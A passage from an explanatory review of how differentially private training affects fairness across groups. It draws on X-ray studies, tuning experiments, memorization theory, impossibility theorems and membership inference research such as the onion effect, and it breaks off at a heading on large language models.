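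Xu and Chen are also more pessimistic about long training than the signal-to-noise calculation. On a fixed privacy budget, the noise variance must grow in proportion to the number of steps, T, so the privacy part of their bound rises with √T. In the signal-to-noise calculation, the gain from extra steps cancels the extra noise.

### Noise on a count and noise in training

When an agency adds noise to counts, a small group is worse off only because an error of the same size is a larger share of a small count. The noise on one group's count doesn't affect another's, and each noisy count is right on average. The agency doesn't need to clip anything, because nobody can add more than 1 to a count of people. The bias in the 2020 census figures came from the post-processing that the Census Bureau did after adding the noise.

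Noise in training works similarly, because a group's signal-to-noise ratio depends roughly on ε times its number of members. But the groups share parameters, so the same noise affects all of them, and the harm to each depends on the curvature of its loss. A large group can also move a shared parameter in a direction that hurts a small group, as in the clipping example. Clipping also introduces bias at every step, before the noise is added.

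Separate parameters for each group would avoid the conflict, but a small group would be more affected by the noise and would no longer benefit from what it has in common with the majority. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes this trade-off for artificial datasets built from noisy statistics. Fitting a separate model to each group generally reduced the unequal harm. Under strong privacy, however, this was less accurate than fitting a single model for everyone, and when the groups differed in size it put the minority at a disadvantage, because the same noise was added to smaller numbers.

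A larger privacy budget also affects the two kinds of harm differently. For a count, a larger ε shrinks the only error. In training, a larger ε permits a smaller σ, but if C stays the same, the clipped sum in the one-parameter example is still +35. To reduce the clipping error, the developer also has to raise C, using part of the extra budget to offset the noise that a higher C adds.

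## Does the gap remain when private models are larger and well tuned?

If small models, small batches and reused settings caused the harm in the early experiments, better training should remove it. Since 2023, researchers have tested this with settings chosen for private training, a pretrained model of 72 million parameters and collections of up to 377,000 X-rays. Under good conditions, the gaps between groups are about as large as they are without privacy, but they still widen on other datasets, including one where private training lowers overall accuracy by less than 2 points.

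### Choosing settings for the private model

Clipping and noise change which learning rate, batch size and other settings work best, so a private model with settings copied from a non-private one may do badly for reasons that have little to do with its privacy guarantee. In *An Empirical Analysis of Fairness Notions under Differential Privacy*, De Oliveira, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of model on each of five datasets about people: a non-private model with tuned settings, a private model with the same settings, and a private model with settings tuned separately. They concluded that private training need not widen the gaps between groups if the developer tunes the private model separately.

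Demelius and colleagues ran significance tests on those results and found weaker support. The private models with copied settings had a significantly larger AUC gap than the non-private ones on only two of the five datasets, so there was little harm for tuning to remove. Tuning removed the harm on one of the two, a set of US income records, but not on the other, the Adult data that Xu and colleagues also used.

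### Chest X-rays

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, a team at Google DeepMind changed the training method as well as the settings. They list four changes that mattered, most important first. First, they used a network that trains well without batch normalization. This common component mixes information between the examples in a batch, which conflicts with per-example clipping. Second, they used much larger batches, with 4,096 X-rays in each step. Third, they tuned the noise multiplier carefully, but not the clipping norm. Fourth, they kept a running average of the model's parameters, so that the noise in the last few steps had less effect on the result.

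They pretrained their model on 14 million public photos of ordinary objects and scenes, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) privately on X-rays. On the CheXpert collection, the model's AUC was 0.892 when fine-tuned with privacy at ε = 8 and 0.900 when fine-tuned without privacy. On the larger MIMIC-CXR collection, its AUC was 0.795 with privacy and 0.811 without. Poor training settings are therefore the most likely reason that the private X-ray models of Suriyakumar and colleagues did no better than guessing.

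The team then subtracted each group's AUC from the AUC for all patients, averaging over 20 training runs. The groups were defined by age, sex, race, type of insurance and some combinations of these. At ε = 8, the average difference between the private and non-private gaps was about zero, whatever the group's size. But on MIMIC-CXR, the largest gaps by race and sex were somewhat bigger in the private models, while the largest gaps by age and insurance were bigger in the non-private ones. The differences also varied more for small groups, so the average is a poor guide to how private training will affect a specific small group.

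Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, using 193,311 X-rays from a German hospital. Their model was small, with 4.9 million parameters, and they did not tune it systematically, but they had pretrained it on 210,652 public X-rays. The table shows its AUC by age.

| Age | Training images | No privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
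|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 4,279 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 30 to 59 | 42,340 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.852 |
| 60 to 69 | 36,882 | 0.897 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| 70 to 79 | 48,864 | 0.887 | 0.863 | 0.817 |
| 80 and over | 21,137 | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The youngest patients were by far the smallest group, yet they had the highest AUC and lost the least with private training. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that older patients' X-rays are harder to read because these patients more often have other illnesses and find it harder to cooperate during imaging. The AUC gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 0.035 without privacy to 0.042 at ε = 7.89 and 0.052 at ε = 0.29. This increase is small and could be chance, since the reported standard deviation of each AUC is about 0.04, but it suggests that private training may do more harm to groups whose X-rays are harder to read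 than to smaller groups.

The results by diagnosis support the same conclusion. At ε = 7.89, AUC fell by 0.038 for congestion and by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. The losses had almost no correlation with the number of cases (0.06) and a moderate correlation with how hard the diagnosis was to predict without private training (0.44). With only eight diagnoses, a correlation of 0.44 is weak evidence.

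Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also trained a model to find pancreatic cancer in 975 CT scans, without pretraining. At ε = 8 it did nearly as well as the non-private model, but at ε of about 1 and below, private training noticeably disadvantaged some age groups. A large dataset and relevant pretraining therefore seem to have helped more than model size.

The X-ray results have two limits. Both studies defined privacy per image rather than per patient, although many patients had several images. The German collection averages more than four images per patient, and for a patient with four, an ε of 7.89 could grow to about 32. The evidence also comes from few teams. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and found only five that explicitly examined fairness. Tayebi Arasteh led three of those five and is also an author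 of the review. One of the three, on recordings of disordered speech, found that private training disproportionately harmed some age groups.

### A proof that the difference shrinks with more data

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, prove a limit on how much private training can change a model's fairness toward a group. Let F_k be the fairness level of group k, for example the model's accuracy on that group minus its overall accuracy. Let h* be the best non-private model and h_priv its private version. In the simplest case, the developer trains h* as usual and then adds Gaussian noise to its parameters to get h_priv. The proof has three steps.

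1. Assume that no example's gradient is longer than Λ, and that the loss is strongly convex, which means it has a single lowest point and curves upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Then replacing one of n people moves the lowest point by at most 2Λ/(μn).
2. The noise only has to hide a movement of that size, so it shrinks as n grows. Its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters, p. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

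   ‖h_priv − h*‖ ≤ Λ · √(32 · p · ln(1.25/δ) · ln(2/ζ)) / (μ · n · ε)

3. A small change in the parameters can flip a prediction only if the model was nearly undecided. The confidence margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any other answer. If moving the parameters by a distance d changes an example's margin by at most L·d, the prediction can flip only when the margin is smaller than L·d. Averaging L/|margin| over the population and over the group gives a constant χ_k, and

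   |F_k(h_priv) − F_k(h*)| ≤ χ_k · ‖h_priv − h*‖

The limit on the change in fairness is therefore proportional to √p/(nε). Doubling the amount of data halves the limit, and quadrupling the number of parameters doubles it. Groups with many borderline cases have a larger χ_k and so a weaker guarantee.

Mangold and colleagues calculated how much, at most, private training could change the accuracy gap between men and women in logistic regression at ε = 1. The limit was 9.75 points with descriptions of 182,339 celebrity photos and 0.26 points with about 1.5 million records from US census surveys. The first limit still allows a large change, but the second rules out a serious one. The private models they trained stayed well inside both limits.

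The proof does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex. Step 3 holds for any two models, but there is still no good limit on the distance between a private network and a non-private one. The proof also leaves out clipping, since it assumes that every gradient is already shorter than Λ and sets the noise accordingly. It therefore does not cover the reversed updates that clipping can cause, as in the one-parameter example.

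Finally, the limit only keeps the private model close to the non-private one, which may itself treat a group badly. By step 1, a group of m people can move h* by at most 2Λm/(μn). In a dataset of a million people, ten members of a group barely affect even the non-private model. The two models then treat the group almost the same way because neither has learned much about it.

### Six datasets and hundreds of settings

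Demelius and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether tuning removes the harm. They used six datasets and ε = 5, and tried up to 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, clipping norm and other settings for each private model. Their networks were small and were not pretrained. The table covers the four datasets on which private training with copied settings widened the accuracy gap between two groups. It gives overall accuracy, with that gap in brackets. The models with copied settings already used the best of three clipping norms.

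| Dataset and groups | No privacy | Private, copied settings | Private, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: men and women | 85.6% (11.3) | 84.9% (12.0) | 85.3% (11.8) |
| Compas, re-arrest: men and women | 65.3% (4.9) | 54.6% (11.5) | 64.8% (2.7) |
| CelebA, gender in photos: with and without glasses | 96.1% (5.4) | 93.8% (9.1) | 94.4% (9.3) |
| Digits: "2" and a scarce "8" | 97.8% (8.8) | 89.8% (33.4) | 91.9% (36.3) |

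On the other two datasets, which cover bar exam results and employment, private training did not significantly widen the accuracy gap. Tuning significantly narrowed the gap on Adult, Compas and the bar exam data, but it removed the harm completely only on Compas. On the photos and the digits, tuning raised overall accuracy but left the gap about as wide as before.

On the Compas data, the accuracy gap between women and men came from a private model that had learned almost nothing, and it disappeared once tuning let the model learn the task. With copied settings, the model was barely better than guessing, and in at least some runs it predicted "no re-arrest" for everyone. That prediction is right for about 61% of the women in the data and 50% of the men, a gap of 11 points, close to the 11.5 that the researchers measured.

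The photo results are harder to reconcile with the view that the harm is an artefact. The tuned private model was only 1.7 points less accurate overall than the non-private one, but a small group's loss barely affects the overall figure. If people with glasses were the less accurate group and made up 7% of the test photos, as in the full dataset, their accuracy fell by about 5.3 points and everyone else's by about 1.4.

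Across the full range of settings, those that made a private model more accurate usually also narrowed its gap. Choosing the most accurate private model is therefore sensible, and Demelius and colleagues doubt that tuning for fairness as well would add much. They also tried a version of DP-SGD modified to narrow the gap, but it did not do so reliably. They used only five runs per comparison and did not correct for the large number of comparisons, and the results might differ for large pretrained models.

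### Why the answer depends on the measure

Most of the early studies measured accuracy, while de Oliveira and colleagues and both X-ray studies relied mainly on AUC. Accuracy can fall while AUC stays the same. Suppose a group has two ill patients and two healthy ones. A non-private model gives the ill patients risk scores of 0.7 and 0.6 and the healthy ones 0.4 and 0.3, so a cut-off of 0.5 classifies all four correctly. A private model gives each patient a score 0.25 lower. The ranking is the same, so AUC is still 1, but all four scores are now below the cut-off. Accuracy falls to 50%, and the share of ill patients that the model misses rises from 0 to 100%. The developer could fix this by lowering the cut-off for that group.

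A model could also lose its ability to rank patients by risk with almost no change in its accuracy. In a group where 95% of people are healthy, for example, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time.

Demelius and colleagues found that the accuracy gap and the AUC gap each widened on four of their six datasets, but not on the same four. On Adult only the accuracy gap widened, and on the employment data only the AUC gap did. AUC is therefore not always the more lenient measure, so the X-ray results can't be dismissed just because they use it. But those results don't show what happens once a hospital sets a cut-off and acts on the scores.

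Error rates can show harm that overall accuracy understates. On the celebrity photos, the model predicts whether a person is a man or a woman. It has two error-rate gaps, one for mistaking women for men and one for mistaking men for women. The larger of the two was 17 points without privacy and 25 points with tuned private training. About 80% of the people with glasses were men, compared with 39% of the others, so a model can use glasses as a clue that someone is a man. The extra errors may have fallen mainly on women with glasses, who make up 1% to 2% of the photos.

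### Which non-private model is the right comparison?

The strongest claims that private training does no special harm compare models "at the same accuracy". The DeepMind team did this with networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. Their private model was 81% accurate at ε = 8, compared with 93% for their non-private one, and had larger gaps between classes. When they stopped training a non-private model early, at about 80% accuracy, its worst class did about as badly as the private model's. They conclude that, at least with balanced classes, the apparent conflict between privacy and fairness is a conflict between privacy and accuracy.

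Suppose a fully trained non-private model is 93% accurate overall and 85% accurate for one group. A private model scores 81% and 62%, and a non-private model that stopped training early scores 80% and 61%. Privacy has done the group no extra harm compared with the non-private model of similar accuracy. But compared with the fully trained model, the private model is 23 points less accurate for the group and 12 points less accurate overall.

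Comparing private and non-private models at equal accuracy helps a researcher test whether clipping and noise harm small groups in some way that other causes of low accuracy do not. A developer deciding whether to train privately needs to compare the private model with the one people would otherwise get, because without privacy the developer would have kept training. Sometimes that alternative is worse than the private model. For example, if a hospital may not use its records without formal protection, the alternative is a model trained without those records, and private training could leave every group better off.

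This partly explains why the DeepMind team disagrees with Demelius and colleagues, who compared private models with the best non-private ones. It matters less for the X-rays, where the private models' AUC was within 0.02 of the non-private models' at ε = 8, so the two comparisons have nearly the same result.

Private training harms scarce classes more than low overall accuracy alone explains, but only when they are very scarce. When the DeepMind team kept only 10% of the training photos of cats, or about 500, the private model never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was about 75%. Cars are easier to recognize. With 25% or 50% of the car photos, the private model did as well on cars as a non-private model of the same overall accuracy, but with 10% it did much worse.

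Random noise also makes the gaps hard to measure. The team trained 50 models at each ε, and the accuracy of a class varied so much between runs that they could not tell which class did worst. One private model might label too many animals as dogs and too few as cats, and in some runs the model recognized only 45% of the cats. Non-private models of the same accuracy varied much less. Using the running average of the parameters removed most of this variation without weakening the privacy guarantee, which already covers every intermediate model. A study that measures a single run without averaging can mistake random variation for a systematic effect. A bad run still harms people who depend on the released model, so averaging is worthwhile even for developers who never measure gaps.

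### What tuning and public data cost

If a developer adds up the budgets of 384 tuning runs at ε = 5, the total is 1,920, which gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. Private versions of random search reduce this privacy loss and account for it, but Demelius and colleagues did not use them, so their stated ε does not include the tuning. They cite evidence that tuning leaks much less in practice than the theory allows, and almost nothing when the attacker cannot interfere with how the developer evaluates the trials. They also expect private tuning to give similar gaps, even though it is less likely to find the best settings, because private models with similar accuracy tended to have similar gaps. Compas is a partial exception, since some of its most accurate models had quite different gaps.

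Good private training also takes more computation. The DeepMind team's private fine-tuning on CheXpert at ε = 8 took 42 hours on a specialized chip, compared with about one hour without privacy.

Pretraining reduces how much a model has to learn from the private data, but the privacy guarantee does not cover the pretraining data. A group that rarely appears in the public data benefits less, because the model must learn more about it from a few clipped, noisy gradients. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report that pretraining seemed to help under-represented groups most, which suggests that a group left out of the public data would miss the most benefit. The benefit also depends on what the model must learn. The DeepMind model was not trained on any chest X-rays before its private training, and general skills such as recognizing edges and textures were apparently enough. A rare dialect or an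 unusual symptom may be harder to learn this way. Pretraining on public photos did not prevent harm in the early experiments with faces and smiles.

### When to expect a large gap

A developer can expect the extra gap to be small when the private model nearly matches the best non-private one and the groups are about equally hard to classify. It also helps if each group has thousands of examples and the model has already learned most of what it needs from public data. The X-ray models at ε of about 8 met most of these conditions. But the smallest group did well partly because its images were easy to read, and 4,279 images of patients over 80 might not have been enough.

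Large gaps are likely when a group has only a few hundred examples and the model is trained from scratch, as with the cats and the digit "8". They are also likely when the non-private model already does badly on a group, or when a few people combine traits that rarely occur together. A strict privacy budget makes these gaps worse, particularly with little data. Mohammadi and colleagues report that accuracy on a skin-image task fell from 69% to about 43% at ε = 3, while chest X-ray models usually lost only a few points at ε of about 10 or somewhat below.

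The group most at risk can also change with the privacy budget. When the DeepMind team varied ε on the CIFAR-10 photos, cats were always the worst class. Of the other classes, excluding birds, deer did worst when ε was below about 4 and dogs did worst above that. This held across random seeds and network designs. A developer who finds the weakest group at one ε therefore has to check again before releasing a model at another.

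## Must a model memorize rare cases to get them right?

Tuning and pretraining on public data nearly closed the gap in the X-ray studies, but private models still failed on very scarce cases, such as the 500 cats. Some loss on rare cases is unavoidable, because differential privacy limits how much a model can learn from one person, and a rare case may appear in only one person's data. This limit is severe only when a handful of people share a case and ε is about 1 or below, and it does not explain most of the measured losses. Without private training, people with rare traits are often the easiest for an attacker to detect in the training data.

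### What counts as memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorization by comparing models trained with and without one example. For a training method A, a dataset S and an example i with input x_i and correct label y_i,

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, trained on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, trained on S without i]

Here h is the trained model, and the probability is over the randomness of training. If a model labels an odd photo of a bee correctly in 95% of the runs that include the photo and 10% of the runs that omit it, the photo's memorization value is 0.85. For a typical photo of a bee, the two figures might be 99% and 98%, a value of 0.01, because the model can learn to label it from the other bee photos. The average value over a dataset is roughly the difference between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones. A model that is 100% accurate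 on its training photos and 76% accurate on new ones has an average memorization value of about 0.24. For language models, "memorization" also covers reproducing training text, which this formula does not measure.

Differential privacy limits this value. Let p be the chance of a correct label with the example and q the chance without it. Leaving δ aside, the definition requires p ≤ e^ε · q, so p − q is at most 1 − e^(−ε). That limit is 0.10 at ε = 0.1, 0.63 at ε = 1 and 0.9997 at ε = 8. Applying the same inequality to the chance of a wrong label as well gives a tighter limit, (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05, 0.46 and 0.9993 at the same values of ε. A strict budget (small ε) therefore rules out memorizing any single example, but the limit at ε = 8 is so close to 1 that it doesn't prevent a model from memorizing every example.

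### Why accuracy can depend on memorizing

Feldman starts by observing that many datasets have a long tail, meaning that rare kinds of example together make up a large share of the data. Bird photos, for instance, show many species in many poses, most of them uncommon. Feldman also assumes that a model cannot label a kind reliably until it has trained on at least one example of it.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photos. Most show common kinds, but 100 uncommon kinds each make up 1 in 1,000 of all photos, and 10,000 extremely rare kinds each make up 1 in a million. On average, about 37 of the uncommon kinds and 10 of the extremely rare kinds will appear in the dataset exactly once. Learning the 37 uncommon photos makes the model right on another 3.7% of future photos, while learning the 10 extremely rare ones adds almost nothing. But a kind that appears once looks the same in the data whether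 it is uncommon or extremely rare, so the training method must memorize all 47 photos to get the benefit of the 37.

Feldman proves a general version of this. Let n be the number of training examples and α the share of all data that a kind makes up. For every kind that appears once and that the model still gets wrong, the expected error rises above the best achievable level by

τ₁ = E[α² · (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α · (1 − α)^(n−1)]

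This is the average share of future data that belongs to a kind, given that it appeared exactly once in the training data. Feldman computes it for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common kind is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and each one that the model misses adds 0.47/n to its error rate on average. With ten equally likely labels, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a method that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 points higher.

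The same reasoning applies to mislabelled examples. If a strange photo has a wrong label, nothing else in the data reveals the mistake, so a method that fits rare labels will memorize the wrong label too. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that models tend to memorize all examples from the tail, although some do not help with any test example.

Feldman also uses the theory to explain why limiting memorization harms some groups more than others. The table uses ten equally likely labels and a memorization limit of 0.5, which reduces accuracy as much as ε = ln 6, or about 1.8.

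| Group | Kinds | Training examples | Best possible error | Extra error from the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

If one dataset contains both the large group and the small one, the limit makes the small group lose more than twice as much as the large one. The varied group is the same size as the large one but loses twice as much, because its examples are spread over more kinds. This agrees with the experiments in which a group's size did not fully predict its loss.

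The argument is weakest where it assumes that the label of one kind of example gives no clue about another. In real data, a bird of an unfamiliar species still resembles other birds. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far results of this type apply to typical datasets. A model has to memorize less when it can infer more from common cases or public data.

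### Measuring the benefit in image models

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on three image collections. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per collection, each on a random 70% of the images. For each image, they compared the models trained on it with those trained without it. This avoided removing each image in turn and retraining, which would have taken millions of runs.

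On ImageNet, about 32% of the training photos had a memorization value of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random photos lowered it by about 2.6. Memorized photos therefore help accuracy more than average photos do. But removing nearly a third of the data lowered accuracy by only a few points, so most memorized photos seem to add little individually.

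The theory also predicts that some individual training photos help the model label particular test photos correctly. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which the model had memorized the training photo (a memorization value of at least 0.25) and training on it raised the chance of labeling the test photo correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, 1,015 in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, and only 35 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that vary little. Of the 888 CIFAR-100 test photos in these pairs, 774 appeared in only one pair.

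They then removed the training photos in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained. Accuracy on the 888 dependent test photos fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, almost entirely because of those 888 photos. This is the clearest evidence that memorizing a rare example can help a model with similar cases while having little effect on others.

Some of the effect is an artefact, because pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same session, which are common in CIFAR-100. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* reports that experiments on such tasks support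 it. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorized rare examples can also help a model combine features.

In another test, Feldman and Zhang trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal representation of each photo, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Just 38 photos then had a memorization value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most memorization had already happened when the network learned the representation. A model that gets good representations from pretraining on public data may therefore need to memorize far less of the private data, but this test did not show that, because the representation came from the same photos.

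Models trained with privacy protection fail on rare examples first, as the theory predicts. Google PAIR describes an experiment that trained digit recognizers at increasing levels of privacy and ranked every handwritten digit by the strictest level at which the model still got it right. With only a little privacy protection, the models misread "3"s that look like a "2" or a "9". They also misread "1"s that slant to the left, which are no harder to recognize than other "1"s but are rare in the data.

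### What a handful of people can teach

Together, k people's records can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. This limits how much a private model can learn about a pattern that appears only in those k people's data.

Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, and only k people's records contain any clue to the right one. A model trained without those records is right 10% of the time. The table shows the highest accuracy that group privacy allows for a model trained with them, ignoring δ.

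| People with the clue | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 16% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At ε = 0.1, a private model cannot learn a symptom that only five patients have, however well its developer tunes it. At ε = 1, this limit applies only to patterns that appear in one or two people's data. At ε = 8, it has practically no effect.

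Group privacy therefore cannot explain the losses in larger groups. With 500 training examples of "8" and ε = 6.23, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private digit model was 20 points less accurate on "8" than the non-private one. The group privacy limit for 500 examples is a factor of e^3115, which is too large to restrict accuracy. Even if each example were a different style of "8", with nothing in common with the others, the limit for a single example would still allow over 99% accuracy on each.

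Even for a simple problem, a private method can need far more examples than the definition of privacy requires. Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, describe a private learner for questions with two possible labels. It flips each training label at random with probability 1/(1 + e^ε), then gives each kind of example its most common label. At ε = 0.1 it flips 47.5% of the labels, so it needs about 1,080 examples of a kind to be right 95% of the time. Another learner could add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the difference between a kind's two label counts and choose the label that comes out ahead. It has the same privacy guarantee but needs only 47 examples to reach that accuracy. Group privacy would allow it with 30. A group of 200 would do badly under the label-flipping learner but well under the counting learner.

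Neither learner would work for photos or text, where no two examples are identical and a model must work out which ones belong together. Sanyal and colleagues cite proofs that, for some learning problems, any private method needs far more data than a non-private one. Privacy itself may therefore force some losses in groups of hundreds or thousands, but this does not follow from group privacy.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

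Several theorems appear to show that privacy, fairness and accuracy are incompatible. Their conclusions depend heavily on their assumptions.

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, define fairness as two groups having the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. They show that differential privacy sometimes makes exact equality impossible, even for an algorithm that knows the whole population, not just a sample. They also prove that an algorithm can be private, accurate and approximately fair with high probability.

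In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found an error in an earlier proof that a private algorithm with equal true positive rates can do no better than give everyone the same answer. The classifier that the proof presents as unfair actually meets the fairness condition. Agarwal then proved a stronger result that covers approximate fairness and many ways of measuring it. If an algorithm satisfies ε-differential privacy with δ = 0 and always produces a fair classifier, it can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same answer.

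The proof has three steps, which a lender's algorithm can illustrate.

1. With δ = 0, a classifier that the algorithm might produce from one dataset must also be possible from any neighbouring dataset, because e^ε times zero is still zero. Repeating this step reaches every possible dataset.
2. Take a classifier that rejects some applicant from group A and approves some applicant from group B. One possible dataset consists almost entirely of applicants like these two, in which nearly all those from group A would repay and nearly all those from group B would default. On that dataset the classifier is grossly unfair.
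3. The algorithm has some chance of producing this classifier there, which breaks the guarantee. Only classifiers that treat everyone alike avoid the problem.

If two datasets differ in 1,000 records and ε = 1, Agarwal's theorem relies on an event whose probability may be as low as 1 in 10^434. The theorem does not apply if a developer accepts fairness with high probability, a small δ, or a guarantee that covers only realistic populations. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) presents two algorithms designed to provide both differential privacy and equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. According to Agarwal, they do so with a δ above zero. The theorem does not depend on group size, so it does not explain why small groups in particular lose accuracy.

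To study small groups, Sanyal and colleagues adapt Feldman's model to a population with a few common kinds and many rare ones. They define unfairness as the error on rare kinds minus the overall error. Their main lemma is that a private algorithm often makes mistakes on any kind with fewer than about (ln 2)/ε examples. If two labels are equally likely, the algorithm is wrong on such kinds more than one time in six. At ε = 0.1 the lemma covers kinds with at most six examples, and above ε = 0.69 the threshold falls below one, so the lemma no longer applies. The lemma also needs a very small δ, because the threshold cannot exceed ln(1/(2δ)), which is about 11 for δ = 10⁻⁵.

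From this they derive lower bounds on unfairness. Their starkest theorem assumes that ε is below 1.11, δ is below 0.01, and the algorithm never errs on a kind that appears more than once in the data. For some populations, the algorithm's overall error is then at most 2.5%, while its error on rare kinds is at least 50 percentage points higher.

The assumption of never erring on frequent kinds is too strong, because no private algorithm can meet it when the labels of different kinds are independent. Suppose a kind has two examples. The algorithm must answer A when both are labeled A and B when both are labeled B, so changing both labels from B to A must raise its chance of answering A from 0 to 1. Under the theorem's privacy budget, changing two records can raise a probability of zero to at most about 0.04. The paper's second theorem avoids this problem by allowing some errors on frequent kinds,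 and its lower bound on unfairness rises as ε shrinks and as the number of rare kinds grows.

Part of this unfairness would exist without privacy. The second theorem assumes at most one training example per rare kind on average. At least 37% of the rare kinds then have no example, so a model without privacy would have to guess their labels too. The theorems therefore show that a private model can have low overall error and still be nearly useless for rare kinds, but they don't show how much worse it is than a non-private one.

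A third theorem covers privacy so strict that the model also fails on common kinds. The gap then narrows because everyone gets poor predictions. With 100,000 examples, ten common kinds and 20% of the population in rare ones, this happens at an ε of about 0.00008, a value no developer would use.

Sanyal and colleagues compared private models with non-private ones on celebrity photos, CIFAR-10 photos and law school records. On all three, the accuracy gap between rare kinds and everyone else grew as ε shrank, as long as the models stayed accurate. The law school models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and do not use DP-SGD, so the pattern does not depend only on clipping gradients. But group size again did not fully explain the gap. When Sanyal and colleagues divided the celebrity photos by a different set of 11 attributes, the rare kinds were about as small as before,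 yet private training did not widen their gap much.

### Who is most exposed without privacy

The argument for accepting some of these losses is that rare examples are also the easiest to detect in a model trained without privacy protection. The standard test is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a certain record was in its training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they have HIV.

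Memorization makes this attack possible, because if a model behaves the same with or without a record, the attacker can't tell whether the record was in the training data. In a leading version, the attacker trains many models with the record and many without it, then checks which set the target model resembles more. Feldman defines memorization by comparing the same two sets of models.

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that models leaked more information about minority subgroups than about other groups in every dataset it tested. Differential privacy reliably reduced this leakage, but it could severely reduce accuracy for under-represented groups. Trying to make a non-private model fairer can increase the leakage. Chang and Shokri's *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that models trained to treat groups equally revealed significantly more about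 disadvantaged subgroups, and that the effect was larger when the training data were more biased.

Some training examples are also more exposed than others when no groups are named. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Papernot and colleagues trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photos and measured how often an attacker could tell that a model had trained on a given photo. With the attack set to wrongly flag only 1 in 10,000 photos that a model had not trained on, it detected 1.5% of those the model had trained on. The rate was 0.1% for the 45,000 least exposed photos, so it was about 14% for the other 5,000, which were mostly atypical or mislabelled.

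Differential privacy limits the detection rate for every record, including the most exposed. At the same false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the limit is 0.03% at ε = 1 and 30% at ε = 8. The 0.03% limit would protect the 5,000 photos almost completely. The 30% limit is higher than the attack's average detection rate on them without differential privacy, so at ε = 8 a developer relies on the real leak being smaller than the formal limit.

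A developer might instead delete the most exposed records and train normally on the rest. Carlini and colleagues tested this by removing the 5,000 most exposed photos and training new models, whose accuracy fell by at most two points. The attack would have detected 0.1% of the remaining photos if they had stayed as safe as before, but it detected 0.6%. Deletion cut the detection rate by a little more than half instead of by a factor of 15, because photos that had been safe were now exposed. Carlini and colleagues call this the onion effect, since removing one layer of outliers exposes another.

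They ruled out several other explanations:

- **Measurement noise.** Two independent sets of 100,000 models gave nearly identical exposure scores, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed photos were the same in both.
- **A smaller dataset.** Removing 5,000 random photos, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack about as successful as before.
- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicate photos.

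The remaining explanation is that a photo is an outlier only relative to the rest of the data, so removing the strangest photos turns the next strangest into outliers.

The effect complicates requests to delete personal data. People who learn that they are easy to detect have the most reason to ask a company to remove their records and retrain the model, and each removal can make others easier to detect. Carlini and colleagues conclude that a privacy audit holds only for the audited dataset, so a person whose measured risk is low today could face a much higher risk after a few other people withdraw. They studied photos of animals and vehicles, but the same reasoning suggests that if five of the ten patients with a rare disease withdrew from a hospital's dataset, the other five would probably become easier to detect, because the model would have fewer similar cases to learn from.

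## What is known about private training of large language models?

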